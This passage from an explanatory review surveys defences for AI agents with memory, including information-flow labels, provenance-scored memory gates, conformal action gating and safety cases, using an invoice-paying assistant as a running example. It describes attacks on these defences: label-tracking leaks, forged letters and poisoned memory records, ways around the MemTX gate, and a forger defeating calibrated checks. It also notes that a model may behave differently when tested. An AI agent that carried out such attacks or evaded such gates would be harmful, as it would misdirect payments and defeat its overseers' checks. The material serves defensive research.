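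*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) says that CaMeL has no general proof that its tracking is sound, and describes two leaks. In one, an attacker wants to know whether a customer's balance is above a certain threshold. The program starts with a public note that the customer is rich, and corrects the note only if the balance is below the threshold. When the balance is above it, the correction never runs, so the software doesn't mark the note as secret. The program can then email the note to the attacker.

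The other leak arises outside the interpreter, in ordinary, untracked software that restarts the program when the policy blocks an attempt. Whether an attempt was blocked can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret. Twenty such facts are enough to pick out one number from a million, so an attacker who can cause repeated attempts could learn the whole balance. Both leaks concern secrets, not payments, but they show that a guarantee about labels covers only the software in which labels are tracked.

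### The cost of blocking untrusted data

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, also hides untrusted text from the model that plans the task. It replaces the text, such as the body of an email, with a variable that the model can pass to a tool without seeing its contents. The model can read the text if it needs to, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES then blocks consequential actions that depend on untrusted data.

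The researchers prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that secret data cannot flow directly into places where an attacker can see it. An attacker could still learn something from the order in which the agent calls its tools. The researchers deliberately allow this because preventing it would rule out too many useful actions. They also assume that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

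On the AgentDojo benchmark, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded without the gate's checks and none with them. The benchmark's scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but the researchers inspected these and found that they were either misjudged or allowed by the policy. The tests used one fixed form of attack. This is less of a weakness here than for the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke, because the gate doesn't depend on how the hostile text is worded.

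The checks made the agents much less useful, as these completion rates without any attack show:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four columns, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks and the unprotected agent about 84%. A stronger model, o1, used the variables better and narrowed the gap. But some of the loss in banking is unavoidable under this policy, since many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Hidden instructions work the same way, and labels alone can't distinguish legitimate instructions from malicious ones. CaMeL has the same difficulty. Garby and colleagues report that its policy checks halved the share of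 AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to the protected agents. In real use, an unprotected agent usually has to ask a person before it does anything consequential, and benchmarks don't count those interruptions. When the researchers counted them, even simple label tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, which takes the policy into account when planning, completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when no approvals were available.

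Prudentia further reduces the number of approvals by letting the user declare a whole text trustworthy. If an email lists ten jobs, the user confirms once instead of ten times. With the invoice assistant, a clerk who confirmed a letter would also approve every account number in it, including any he hadn't read. Kolluri and colleagues measured approvals without attacks and assumed that people would grant them, so their results don't show how often someone would approve a forgery.

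### Newer proofs about agent software

Proofs generally cover only simple gates, and the work of Garby and colleagues comes closest to an exception. Their small programming language for agents, LLMbda, gives every value a label, and every operation passes the labels on. They proved a theorem about every program in the language, including programs that the model writes while it works. Roughly, if two inputs look the same to an observer, the observer's chances of seeing each possible result are compatible for both inputs. This is stronger than explicit secrecy because it also covers what an observer could infer from the program's choices. The theorem does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes.

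The proof is also unusual because a computer checked it, using the proof assistant Lean, and because it applies to the software that calls the model. Many proofs describe a simplified version of a system, and the real program may differ from it. Still, the theorem covers only the flow of data and does not establish whether the model's decisions are sensible.

A user can override a label in LLMbda, but the override must be explicit in the program, where an auditor can find it. Garby and colleagues prove that declaring data trustworthy doesn't weaken the protection of secrets. For instance, if the firm's clerk confirms a new account number, his confirmation doesn't allow the assistant to reveal another supplier's prices.

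In AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent built in this language completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when run without its policy checks. Two of the 1,296 attacks on the agent succeeded. This is compatible with the theorem, because an attack can do harm through a data flow that the policy permits.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents working together and shows that its design keeps control of the plan and enforces a given security policy. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan the agents follow. For example, the invoice plan might be to consult a clerk when a letter mentions a change of bank and to pay otherwise. A forger could then get the assistant to pay, without adding any step to the plan, by wording his letter so that the quarantined model overlooks the change.

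*CaMeLoT* addresses a limit of policies that examine one tool call at a time. Such a policy can require a trusted account number for each payment, but it isn't well suited to requiring that the assistant eventually pay or return every bill it has put on hold, because that depends on the whole sequence of events. The paper uses temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about what must always or eventually happen.

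FIDES can also accept a yes-or-no answer extracted from untrusted text, on the grounds that one bit is too little to contain a hostile instruction, though the researchers did not use this option in their tests. This limits how much an attacker can communicate, but if the question is whether a $400,000 bill is ready for payment, one false "yes" is enough for him to steal that amount.

One of the FIDES test runs also shows that following a rule does not guarantee the safety the rule is meant to provide. The user had asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent decided that a transaction was suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the transaction's description. This was a guess, but the policy allowed it, as designed, because the agent had used only trusted data.

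### MAP-Graph

MAP-Graph, a memory system for teams of agents, replaces the two labels with a score. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, record how each memory was made from earlier ones, so that the system can trace a summary back to its sources. They calculate the trust in a record as

$$\rho = S \times I \times F \times P \times V \times A$$

S is the lowest trust score among the record's sources, and I is a penalty for suspicious ancestors. F falls each time an agent rewrites the information. P is 1 if the agent may read the record and 0 otherwise, V is a bonus for well-trusted ancestors, and A is the reliability of the agent that wrote the record.

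Suppose a forged letter has a source score of 0.8 but also a mark that its sender is untrusted, and an agent has condensed it into a summary. With the paper's settings, the summary scores

$$0.8 \times 0.25 \times 0.87 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.95 \approx 0.17$$

When an agent proposes an action, a gate applies four rules in order:

1. Block a high-risk action if any record behind it has an untrusted, private or withdrawn ancestor.
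2. Ask for verification or ask the user if no usable record supports a medium- or high-risk action.
3. Step in if any supporting record has such an ancestor or the agent may not read it.
4. Allow the action only if the best supporting record scores at least 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for most actions, or 0.85 for a high-risk action.

The system allowed unsafe actions in 41 of 2,700 synthetic tasks (1.52%), while the best of the seven alternatives allowed them in 20.81%. All 41 were among the 450 tasks (9.11%) that tested whether the gate adjusted to the risk of an action. None of the 450 tasks with a poisoned record ended in an unsafe action, but these tasks are ten variants each of 45 basic cases. If all variants of a case succeed or fail together, the upper bound on the failure rate is 6.4%.

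The poisoned tasks also favour the gate because the benchmark supplies the trust information. They don't show what happens when a forged record looks trustworthy or has lost its origin. By the formula, a record with no known source gets a default S of 0.8 and can score 0.76, which is enough for a medium-risk action. A firm would do better to give such records U.

The gate chose exactly the right response in 72.7% of tasks. The paper's 95% success rate also includes cases in which the gate intervened but chose the wrong kind of intervention. Wang and colleagues describe their rules as a policy layer and say they have not proved that an allowed action is safe.

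### MemTX

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows an idea from databases, where a change stays provisional until the system commits it. A new memory starts as tentative. Before committing it, the software checks the evidence for it, its period of validity, conflicts with other records and the state of the records it came from. The last status a record can reach is "action-safe". The gate blocks irreversible actions, such as refunds and outgoing emails, while certain tentative records await a decision. Actions that the firm has put in the highest risk class also require at least one action-safe record.

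If someone withdraws a record, the software looks for everything the agent derived from it. It withdraws the derived beliefs, sets summaries aside to be rebuilt, and logs any irreversible action already taken. That would help the firm after a forgery, but only with records whose origin the assistant had noted.

The researchers tested the gate and the repair process with 10,000 random sequences of operations. They also had a computer check all 5,530,160 distinct states that the system could reach with up to four records, three simultaneous transactions and ten steps. During development, this second check exposed an error in the repair process, which the researchers fixed. The final run found no violations. Unlike a proof by induction, the check doesn't cover a memory with more than four records.

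The verified property is also weaker than it sounds, because the one action-safe record required for the highest risk class need not have anything to do with the action. The gate could approve a payment to a forged account because a record of the supplier's opening hours was action-safe. Li and colleagues confirmed with a scripted test that an unrelated record satisfies the condition. They tested this part of the gate separately, but didn't use it in their main runs with language models.

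MemTX caused no harm in 24 simulated refund episodes with each of five models. Even if the episodes are independent, this result is consistent with a harm rate of up to about 12% for each model, at 95% confidence.

A harder set of tests revealed two ways around the protection. In the first, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without declaring where it came from, and then acted on it. Every model failed every such case, with MemTX and with all eight alternatives. In the second, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated record that arrived after a correction, but the agent submitted it again in a new transaction. MemTX then no longer treated the record as late and instead compared the authority of the two sources. In the invoice assistant, rule 2 would prevent the undeclared copying only if the software applied the labels itself rather than relying on the model to report its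 sources.

### How SafeCommit decides when to act

Labels can't show that a genuine account number is out of date. *SafeCommit* handles this kind of uncertainty by keeping a set of possible worlds, each with different answers to the questions that determine whether an action is safe. It allows an action only if the action is safe in every remaining world.

Suppose the invoice assistant has an old account number in memory and a letter announcing a new one:

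| Possible world | Pay the old account | Pay the new account |
|---|---|---|
| The letter is genuine | Unsafe | Safe |
| The letter is forged | Safe | Unsafe |
| The supplier has closed and both accounts belong to others | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Neither payment is safe in all three worlds, so the assistant looks for a harmless check that will rule out the worlds in which one of the payments would be unsafe. A call to the supplier might rule out the second and third, and the assistant could then pay the new account. If no practical check settles the matter, it waits, refers the bill to a person or declines to pay.

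Deciding which worlds to keep is the difficult part. The software scores each world by how badly it fits the evidence, based on the age and origin of records and how well they agree. To set a cut-off, the researchers calculate the true world's score in each of a set of past cases where the truth is known. With 2,000 such cases and a target risk α of 5%, the cut-off is the 1,901st smallest score. In a new case, the software keeps every world that scores no higher than the cut-off.

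The cut-off works if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any order of the 2,001 cases was equally likely. The true world's score in the new case is then equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it falls among the first 1,901 is at least 95%. This technique, called conformal prediction, requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

The proof takes two lines. If the true world is in the set, any action the software allows is safe there. So the software can allow an unsafe action only when the true world is missing from the set, which happens in at most a fraction α of cases.

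The true world can also be missing because nobody thought of it. If this happens with probability β, then

$$P(\text{unsafe action}) \le \beta + (1-\beta)\alpha \le \alpha + \beta$$

The paper tests the method in a simulator where the true world, the safety of each action and the result of each check are known exactly. With a 5% target, the software took an unsafe action in 2.6% of episodes and completed the task in 97.4%. It needed about one check for every two episodes. Acting on the single most plausible world was unsafe in 41.2% of episodes. Without checks, the software was about as safe (2.5%) but completed only 44.7% of tasks, because it refused to act in more than half of them.

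The 2.6% rate is lower than the target because omitting the true world doesn't always lead to a harmful choice. When the researchers left out the true world in about 10% of episodes, the rate of unsafe actions rose to 10.1%, below the bound of 15.1%. The software acted in all of those episodes. Nothing in the information available to it showed that the true world was missing, so better calibration could not have helped.

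For the invoice firm, a 5% target would be far too loose because it would permit up to 500 unsafe payments in 10,000. A target of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 past cases, because with fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of scores. Someone would also have to determine the correct answer for each case. The guarantee applies to one decision at a time, so a firm that wants to limit its risk over a whole month has to divide the allowed risk among all that month's payments.

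### Where an attacker breaks the argument

A forged letter is not exchangeable with the calibration cases taken from last year's mail, because the forger wrote it to get past the assistant and nobody wrote the calibration cases for that purpose.

Suppose the cut-off score is 0.7. The forger sends three consistent letters over two months, copies the supplier's letterhead and adds a message that seems to come from the bank. The world in which the letters are forged now conflicts with four records and scores 0.8, so the software drops it. The new account is correct in all the remaining worlds, so the assistant pays without telephoning anyone. For this forger, the chance that the true world stays in the set is zero, although it may still be 95% for ordinary mail.

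A forger can also exploit a world that the designers left out. If he first gets a false telephone number into the assistant's memory, the assistant's check will reach him, and he will confirm the account. The designers could prevent this only by including a world in which the telephone number is forged too. A β of 2% on ordinary mail gives no protection, because β can be 100% for a forger who has found the gap.

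The simulator included poisoned records, and unsafe actions remained below the 5% target in those episodes, at 3.9%. But the same program generated the poisoned records for calibration and for testing, so the two sets were exchangeable by design. Adding red-team attacks to the calibration cases would help against similar attacks, until attackers changed their methods. *SafeCommit* lists adaptation by attackers among the things a full study would still have to test, and warns against using the software to justify high-impact actions without further validation.

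The 5% is also an average, so if forged letters made up 1% of cases, the method could fail on all of them and still meet its target.

The label proof and the calibrated set have different weaknesses, so the firm could use them together. The gate would require a telephone call to a number from the signed contract for every account number marked U. For account numbers marked T, the assistant could use a method like SafeCommit's to decide whether the number might be out of date. If the labels were correct and the gate controlled every payment, a forged letter could not lead to a payment to the forger's account based on a score alone.

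### The dispute over proofs for AI safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) goes much further than payment gates and proposes building AI systems around three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the actions meet the specification. SafeCommit has the same structure on a small scale, with a set of possible worlds, a table of safe actions and a rule for combining them.

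Supporters of this approach argue that tests can never cover every situation, and that a capable system may behave differently when it recognises a test. A proof doesn't depend on how the system behaves during testing. A small, simple checker can also control a much more complicated system, as the gate does in the invoice assistant. Supporters also accept proofs that set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

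Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a description, so its value in the real world depends on how accurate the description is. For many of the harms people fear most, such as those involving biology or human behaviour, nobody has a detailed enough model or enough data about the current state of the world, and stronger theorem provers would not supply either.

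The results in *SafeCommit* support this objection. Leaving out the true world in a tenth of cases made unsafe actions almost four times as frequent, even in a simulator with only three to six possible worlds per case. A real office has many more relevant possibilities, and nobody has measured how often a system would miss the true one.

The objection has less force against proofs about software itself. The label proof needs no model of banks, suppliers or forgers, because it concerns only what the firm's own programs do with data. Its assumptions can still be false, as CaMeL's leaks show, but programmers can inspect the code and repair it. How much proofs can contribute to AI safety therefore depends largely on how many important dangers rules about software can prevent. The firm can prove that the assistant never sends money to an account number from a letter without confirmation, but no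 proof about its software can show that the number in a signed contract still belongs to the supplier, so the firm has to ask the supplier.

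## Building a safety case from the different kinds of evidence

The invoice firm now has 1,000 test payments without a mistake, its red team's reports and a proof about the labels on account numbers. Its directors have to decide whether the assistant may pay real bills, and each piece of evidence covers only part of that question. A safety case explains in writing how the evidence together supports a decision, so that other people can look for flaws in the reasoning.

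The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says they became an alternative to fixed rules after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics objected that such rules didn't encourage developers to assess their systems comprehensively. A developer who writes a safety case has to argue that the system is safe for a particular use, instead of only showing that it complies with fixed rules.

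### How a case fits together

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "in ordinary use, the assistant sends at most 0.3% of payments to a wrong account". The evidence for this claim is the results of the 1,000 test payments. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. Here, the firm drew the test invoices at random from last year's and expects next year's to be similar. If two large banks merge and half the suppliers get new account numbers, the merger is a defeater, because it makes the argument fail even though nothing is wrong with the evidence.

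People who write safety cases easily leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim because it seems obvious to them. Feakins and colleagues found this in a template by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, where the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows how the step from evidence to claim can fail. A company may carry out its emergency procedure perfectly in a drill, but if there are signs that it would ignore the procedure in a real emergency, the drill is weak evidence of how it would act in one.

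Barrett and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0. As long as a defeater is open, the claim it targets and every claim that depends on that claim count as unsupported. The developers can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt after assessing the risk.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* presents a safety case for a coding agent. The case still has some open defeaters, or unresolved reasons to doubt it. One is that someone might use the agent in a forbidden way without anyone noticing. The paper argues that open defeaters don't mean the case will fail. Many would defeat an argument that the agent can't cause harm, but the case relies mainly on safeguards that would still work if the agent could.

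### Four claims and what would defeat them

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No harm occurred in these tests | Complete records and a reliable check for harm | A harm that the check missed |
| Harm is rarer than a stated rate in ordinary use | Enough independent tests that match the operational profile | Repeated scenarios counted as new ones, a change in the business, or a model that behaves differently in tests |
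| Named attackers with a stated budget rarely succeed | Adaptive attacks with that access and budget, followed until harm could occur | An equally equipped tester who succeeds often, or an available channel that nobody tried |
| A stated property holds for every input, under listed assumptions | A proof, and separate evidence for each assumption | An error in the proof, or one false assumption |

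The claims generally get harder to support from top to bottom, but establishing a lower claim doesn't establish the ones above it. For example, the label proof doesn't rule out payments to an outdated account.

The claim about past tests is the safest to make because no later event can make it false. But because it covers only the past, it is of little use to directors who have to decide about the future. Many safety statements are misleading because they combine evidence from one row with wording from another, as when a developer finds no failures in a benign test and calls the agent secure.

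### A case for the invoice assistant

All the evidence has to be about the same version of the assistant. The firm made its 1,000 test payments before it installed the gate, and its red team attacked a version with a weakness the firm has since fixed. The firm therefore repeats both tests on the finished version, with new invoices and letters.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers first define the system, its setting and the outcomes they consider unacceptable. Developers then justify their assumptions about the setting and assess the system's parts, first separately and then together. A short case for the invoice assistant might read as follows.

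For the next six months, the assistant is safe enough to pay bills of up to $5,000 from suppliers with signed contracts, without a clerk checking each payment. Three claims support this:

1. In ordinary use, at most 0.3% of payments go to a wrong account. The assistant paid 1,000 fresh invoices, drawn at random, without a mistake.
2. The assistant never pays an account number that came from outside material unless staff confirm it for that payment. The label proof establishes this for every possible letter, if its assumptions hold.
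3. A forger who has a supplier's old invoices and sends five letters gets money at most about 5% of the time. Testers with old invoices sent 300 letters and learned the outcome of each. Staff answered requests for confirmation without knowing which letters were tests, and the firm followed every letter until the supplier's next bill. No money went to the testers.

The case does not cover dishonest employees, attackers who break into the accounting software, or bills above $5,000, which clerks continue to pay.

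The directors still have to decide how much risk to accept. The 0.3% bound allows up to 30 wrong payments a month, worth up to $150,000. If that is too much, the firm needs more clean tests or a lower limit on the bills the agent can pay. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting a lower acceptable probability for more severe outcomes, and the firm follows this advice by leaving the largest bills to clerks.

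The third claim is limited to five letters because the 300 failures give an upper bound of about 1% per letter, which adds up to about 5% over five letters. To show that a forger with 300 letters succeeds at most 5% of the time, the firm would need 59 separate series of 300 letters, or 17,700 letters in total, all without a success.

The proof has no such limit, but it doesn't show whether clerks check what they confirm. The red team therefore tests whether a forger can get them to confirm a false number. The benign test covers mistakes that involve no forger, including payments to outdated numbers still labeled as trusted.

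The proof's assumptions need tests of their own:

| Assumption | How the firm can test it |
|---|---|
| Staff mark an account number as trusted only if it comes from a genuine contract | Slip forged contracts in among the new ones, and see whether staff enter them |
| Everything made from outside material gets the untrusted label | Put unique account numbers in test letters, then search the memory for trusted copies after the assistant has summarized its records |
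| Nobody can change a label in the memory store | Try to change one, and compare the store with a log that nobody can edit |
| Every payment goes through the gate | Compare the bank statement with the gate's log every day |
| Staff check before they confirm | Send them forged requests, and count how many they approve |

Suppose staff reject all 100 forged requests in the last test. The upper bound on their approval rate for forgeries is then 3%. If forgers prompted 20 requests a month, the firm could still lose up to 0.6 payments a month on average, or $3,000 if each payment is at the $5,000 limit. Staff may also be more alert if they have seen a test forgery recently than if they haven't seen one for a year, so the firm should keep sending test forgeries.

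### Why the results do not multiply

The firm might be tempted to multiply the 0.3% for ordinary mistakes by the 1% for forged letters, and report a risk of about one in 33,000. That would be right only if money went astray when an ordinary mistake and a successful forgery happened independently to the same payment, and never otherwise. In fact, either is enough. If a is the share of payments under attack, m the rate of ordinary mistakes and f the success rate of attacks, then

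$$P(\text{wrong payment}) = (1-a)\,m + a\,f$$

If one payment in 10,000 is under attack, the two upper bounds give a total of 0.3%, a hundred times the figure from multiplication. Even this formula doesn't give the firm a reliable number, because forgers decide how often to attack and can become more skilled. The values for m and f also come from different populations, one from last year's mail and the other from two testers' letters.

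The proof has no failure rate to put into the formula, so the firm would have to guess how likely the proof's assumptions are to hold. The three results can also be wrong for the same reason. If nobody at the firm remembered that replies from the accounting software can change account numbers, then the benign test, the instructions to the red team and the proof would probably all leave this out.

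The firm can separately calculate how confident it is in the case itself. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. A forecaster may predict sun and also know that such predictions are right 95% of the time. The invoice assistant's 0.3% is like the prediction of sun, and doubts about whether last year's invoices are a fair sample affect how confident the firm can be in that figure.

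Suppose the firm is 95% confident in each of the three claims and needs all of them to be true. Adding up the doubts gives at least

$$1 - (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 85\%$$

Multiplying the confidences gives 86%, but this figure is valid only if the doubts are independent. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but adding the doubts gives a valid lower limit on the overall confidence even if they are related.

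The researchers applied both methods to one part of the UK AI Security Institute's template, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. To be 95% confident in this claim, the developer would have to be about 99.3% confident in each of its seven components. The researchers also tried lower, invented figures, such as 60% confidence that monitoring would detect an attack within a day. With these figures, multiplying the confidences gave an overall confidence of 20%, and adding the doubts gave zero.

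These methods also give more thorough safety cases lower confidence, because each extra claim that carries any doubt reduces the total. Barrett and colleagues suggest having several language models act as a panel of experts to make the estimates more reproducible, though reproducible estimates can still be wrong. They find the process useful even though the numbers are hard to establish. If the firm is 99% confident in its labels but only 80% confident in its clerks, it knows to spend its next month of testing on the clerks.

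### The case with one piece missing

Without the red-team result and the firm's tests of its staff with forged contracts and requests, the strongest claim would be that in ordinary use, at most 0.3% of payments go to a wrong account, and no account number from outside receives money without a confirmation. This claim would still depend on the labels being right and every payment going through the gate. The firm couldn't say how often forgers would get a confirmation.

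If the firm kept the red-team result but had no proof, it could claim the same 0.3% for ordinary use and add that two testers with old invoices had tried 300 letters and all had failed. The gate might work as well as before, but the firm would know only that these letters hadn't got past it and the clerks. A more skilled forger might find a wording that moves a false number into a trusted record, and then no clerk would see it.

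### Safety cases for AI

Published work on AI safety cases is mostly about catastrophes, so the firm has to be selective in applying it to a payment assistant. Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument: the system can't cause the harm (inability), safeguards would stop it (control), it could cause the harm but reliably behaves well (trustworthiness), or credible AI advisers judge it safe (deference). The firm can't argue inability, because an assistant that couldn't send money would be useless. The firm's label proof belongs in a control argument, and its benign test belongs in a trustworthiness argument. One threat to the trustworthiness argument, according to Clymer and colleagues, is that users may together put more effort into finding weaknesses than the evaluators did.

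In 2025, Clymer and other colleagues followed this with *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, in which a red team estimates how much effort it takes to get around a model's safeguards. The developer then uses that estimate to model how much the safeguards would deter misuse. The firm would need a similar model to estimate how many forgers give up after five letters.

Feakins and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024 and that its researchers have since written several templates and sketches. They criticise this work for arguing mainly that a finished system is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that tests are only one part of the argument. The decision to keep account numbers away from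 the model in the invoice assistant is an engineering decision of this kind.

AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and offers early guidelines. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases and thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible.

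Nobody appears to have published a safety case for an agent with stored memory. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) comes closest. It recommends that developers govern memory as its own safety boundary, with separate controls on writing, keeping, retrieving and deleting records, and suggests "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence" as the default. Under that default, the invoice assistant would store only what it needs for payments, in a form staff can read and withdraw.

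### When to reopen the case

An agent with memory changes with every record it writes, whereas most engineered systems stay roughly as they were when someone approved them. After a month, the invoice assistant may have thousands of records added since approval. The label proof still applies because it covers any number of steps. The benign and red-team tests used particular copies of the memory, so the firm should repeat a sample of both on a current copy about once a month.

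Some events should reopen the case immediately:

| Event | Benign test | Red-team result | Label proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Repeat | Repeat | Still holds if the software around the model is unchanged |
| New way to write to memory, such as staff chat | Repeat with the new channel in use | Attack the new channel | Check how the software labels what comes in |
| New tool | Repeat with tasks that use it | Attack through it and with it | Check that it can't pay or relabel anything without the gate |
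| Poisoned record found | Repeat after the repair | Find out how the record got in, and try variations | Check the record's label |

If the poisoned record is labeled untrusted, the proof's assumptions may still hold, and the gate would have required confirmation before a payment to the account. If it is labeled trusted, at least one assumption is false, and the firm should stop automatic payments and check every trusted number that entered memory the same way.

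Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and withdraw approval if it doesn't. They also recommend a new assessment before anyone extends the period the case covers, so the firm's claim ends after six months even if nothing seems to have changed.

Monitoring can strengthen the safety case as well as reopen it. If the assistant makes 30,000 real payments in three months and none goes to a wrong account, the upper bound on the rate of ordinary mistakes falls to about 1 in 10,000. The firm doesn't have to argue that these payments resemble the operational profile, because they come from actual use. It must still argue that it would have noticed a wrong payment, for example because unpaid suppliers complain. The record is also only weak evidence of safety against forgers, who may not have tried yet.

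How quickly the firm detects a successful forgery also matters. If it finds out only when a supplier complains after 30 days, the assistant will have made another 10,000 payments by then. A daily check of all newly confirmed account numbers would reduce that to about 330.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company had to reassess a model that works on tasks for a long time. After employees began using it internally, the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on the new tests also made it behave more safely in use. The firm could likewise add every real forgery to its tests.

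However, Barrett and colleagues point out that developers often rely on monitoring for dangers they can't foresee, and because they can't foresee them, they can't be sure that monitoring would detect them. A limit on the size of payments works even when monitoring misses something.

### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In 2014 she summarized her objections to safety cases on a mailing list for safety engineers, beginning with confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and reviewers who follow their argument tend to do the same.

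She also doubts that regulators can judge every kind of argument. One European regulator told her he accepted probability calculations because the systems had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail. When she asked how he knew the calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer. The firm's directors would be in the same position if they approved the assistant because of a label proof they couldn't follow.

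The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 supports her concern. The accident report named safety cases as a major contributor and described a "culture of paper safety", according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. Even Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases and consider some of the criticisms easy to reject, call the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. Their paper, *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, also says that very little research has examined whether safety cases work.

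Barrett and colleagues reply that developers should expect this bias and appoint people with the opposite aim. They compare the arrangement to a court, where a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each argue one side. The team first searches for defeaters itself, partly by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who didn't work on the case, and then outsiders, look for more, and the team revises the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said this was partly because the reviewers weren't strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

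A hostile reviewer could find a gap in the invoice case. A fraudster could set up a company, sign a genuine contract with the firm and send bills for goods he never delivers. Staff would enter his account number as trusted, and the assistant would pay the right account. All three supporting claims could be true while the firm lost up to $5,000 on each bill. To close the gap, the firm could have the gate allow payment only for bills that match an order and a delivery note.

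Clymer and colleagues also recommend a separate "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases, which were invented to replace safety cases, have been reviewed and rejected by authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence. Software can help find defeaters (reasons a safety case's argument might fail), but *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) cites a comparison in which language models' output was relatively good but not good enough to certify critical systems without people.

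Leveson prefers a required process, because developers who have to follow one can't choose which evidence to submit. The firm can follow this advice by fixing its tests in advance and reporting every result, but it also needs to justify its choice of tests. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* observes that a committee works out the general safety argument behind a standard but usually doesn't write it down. Leveson also wants rules based on historical experience, and agents with memory are too new to have much precedent. For now, a firm that uses them has to make its own safety argument, preferably with a reviewer who can delay approval and gains nothing from granting it.

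### What the rules ask for

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act concern evidence of this kind, though the Act doesn't require a safety case like the firm's. Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and treats errors and faults separately from deliberate attacks such as data poisoning. In July 2026, an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. An assistant that only pays a firm's bills is probably not high-risk under the Act.

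Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to evaluate their models, carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies the rules on systemic risk. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company has to review its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months and revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

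These duties fall on the company that provides the model. The invoice firm might learn from the provider's reports how well the model resists attacks, but not how well the firm's own memory store, tools and clerks would withstand them. Neither article sets a maximum failure rate or a number of attack attempts.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the national standards institute, has run experiments on agent hijacking. The center concluded that tests should adapt to new defences, that results for each task can be informative alongside the average, and that repeated attempts may give more realistic results. In January 2026, it published a request for information on the security of AI agents, which may lead to technical guidelines (Federal Register, 2026). The center's testing advice doesn't bind the firm, but its red team can follow it by writing new letters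 after each repair, reporting results separately for each kind of payment, and stating how many letters it sent.
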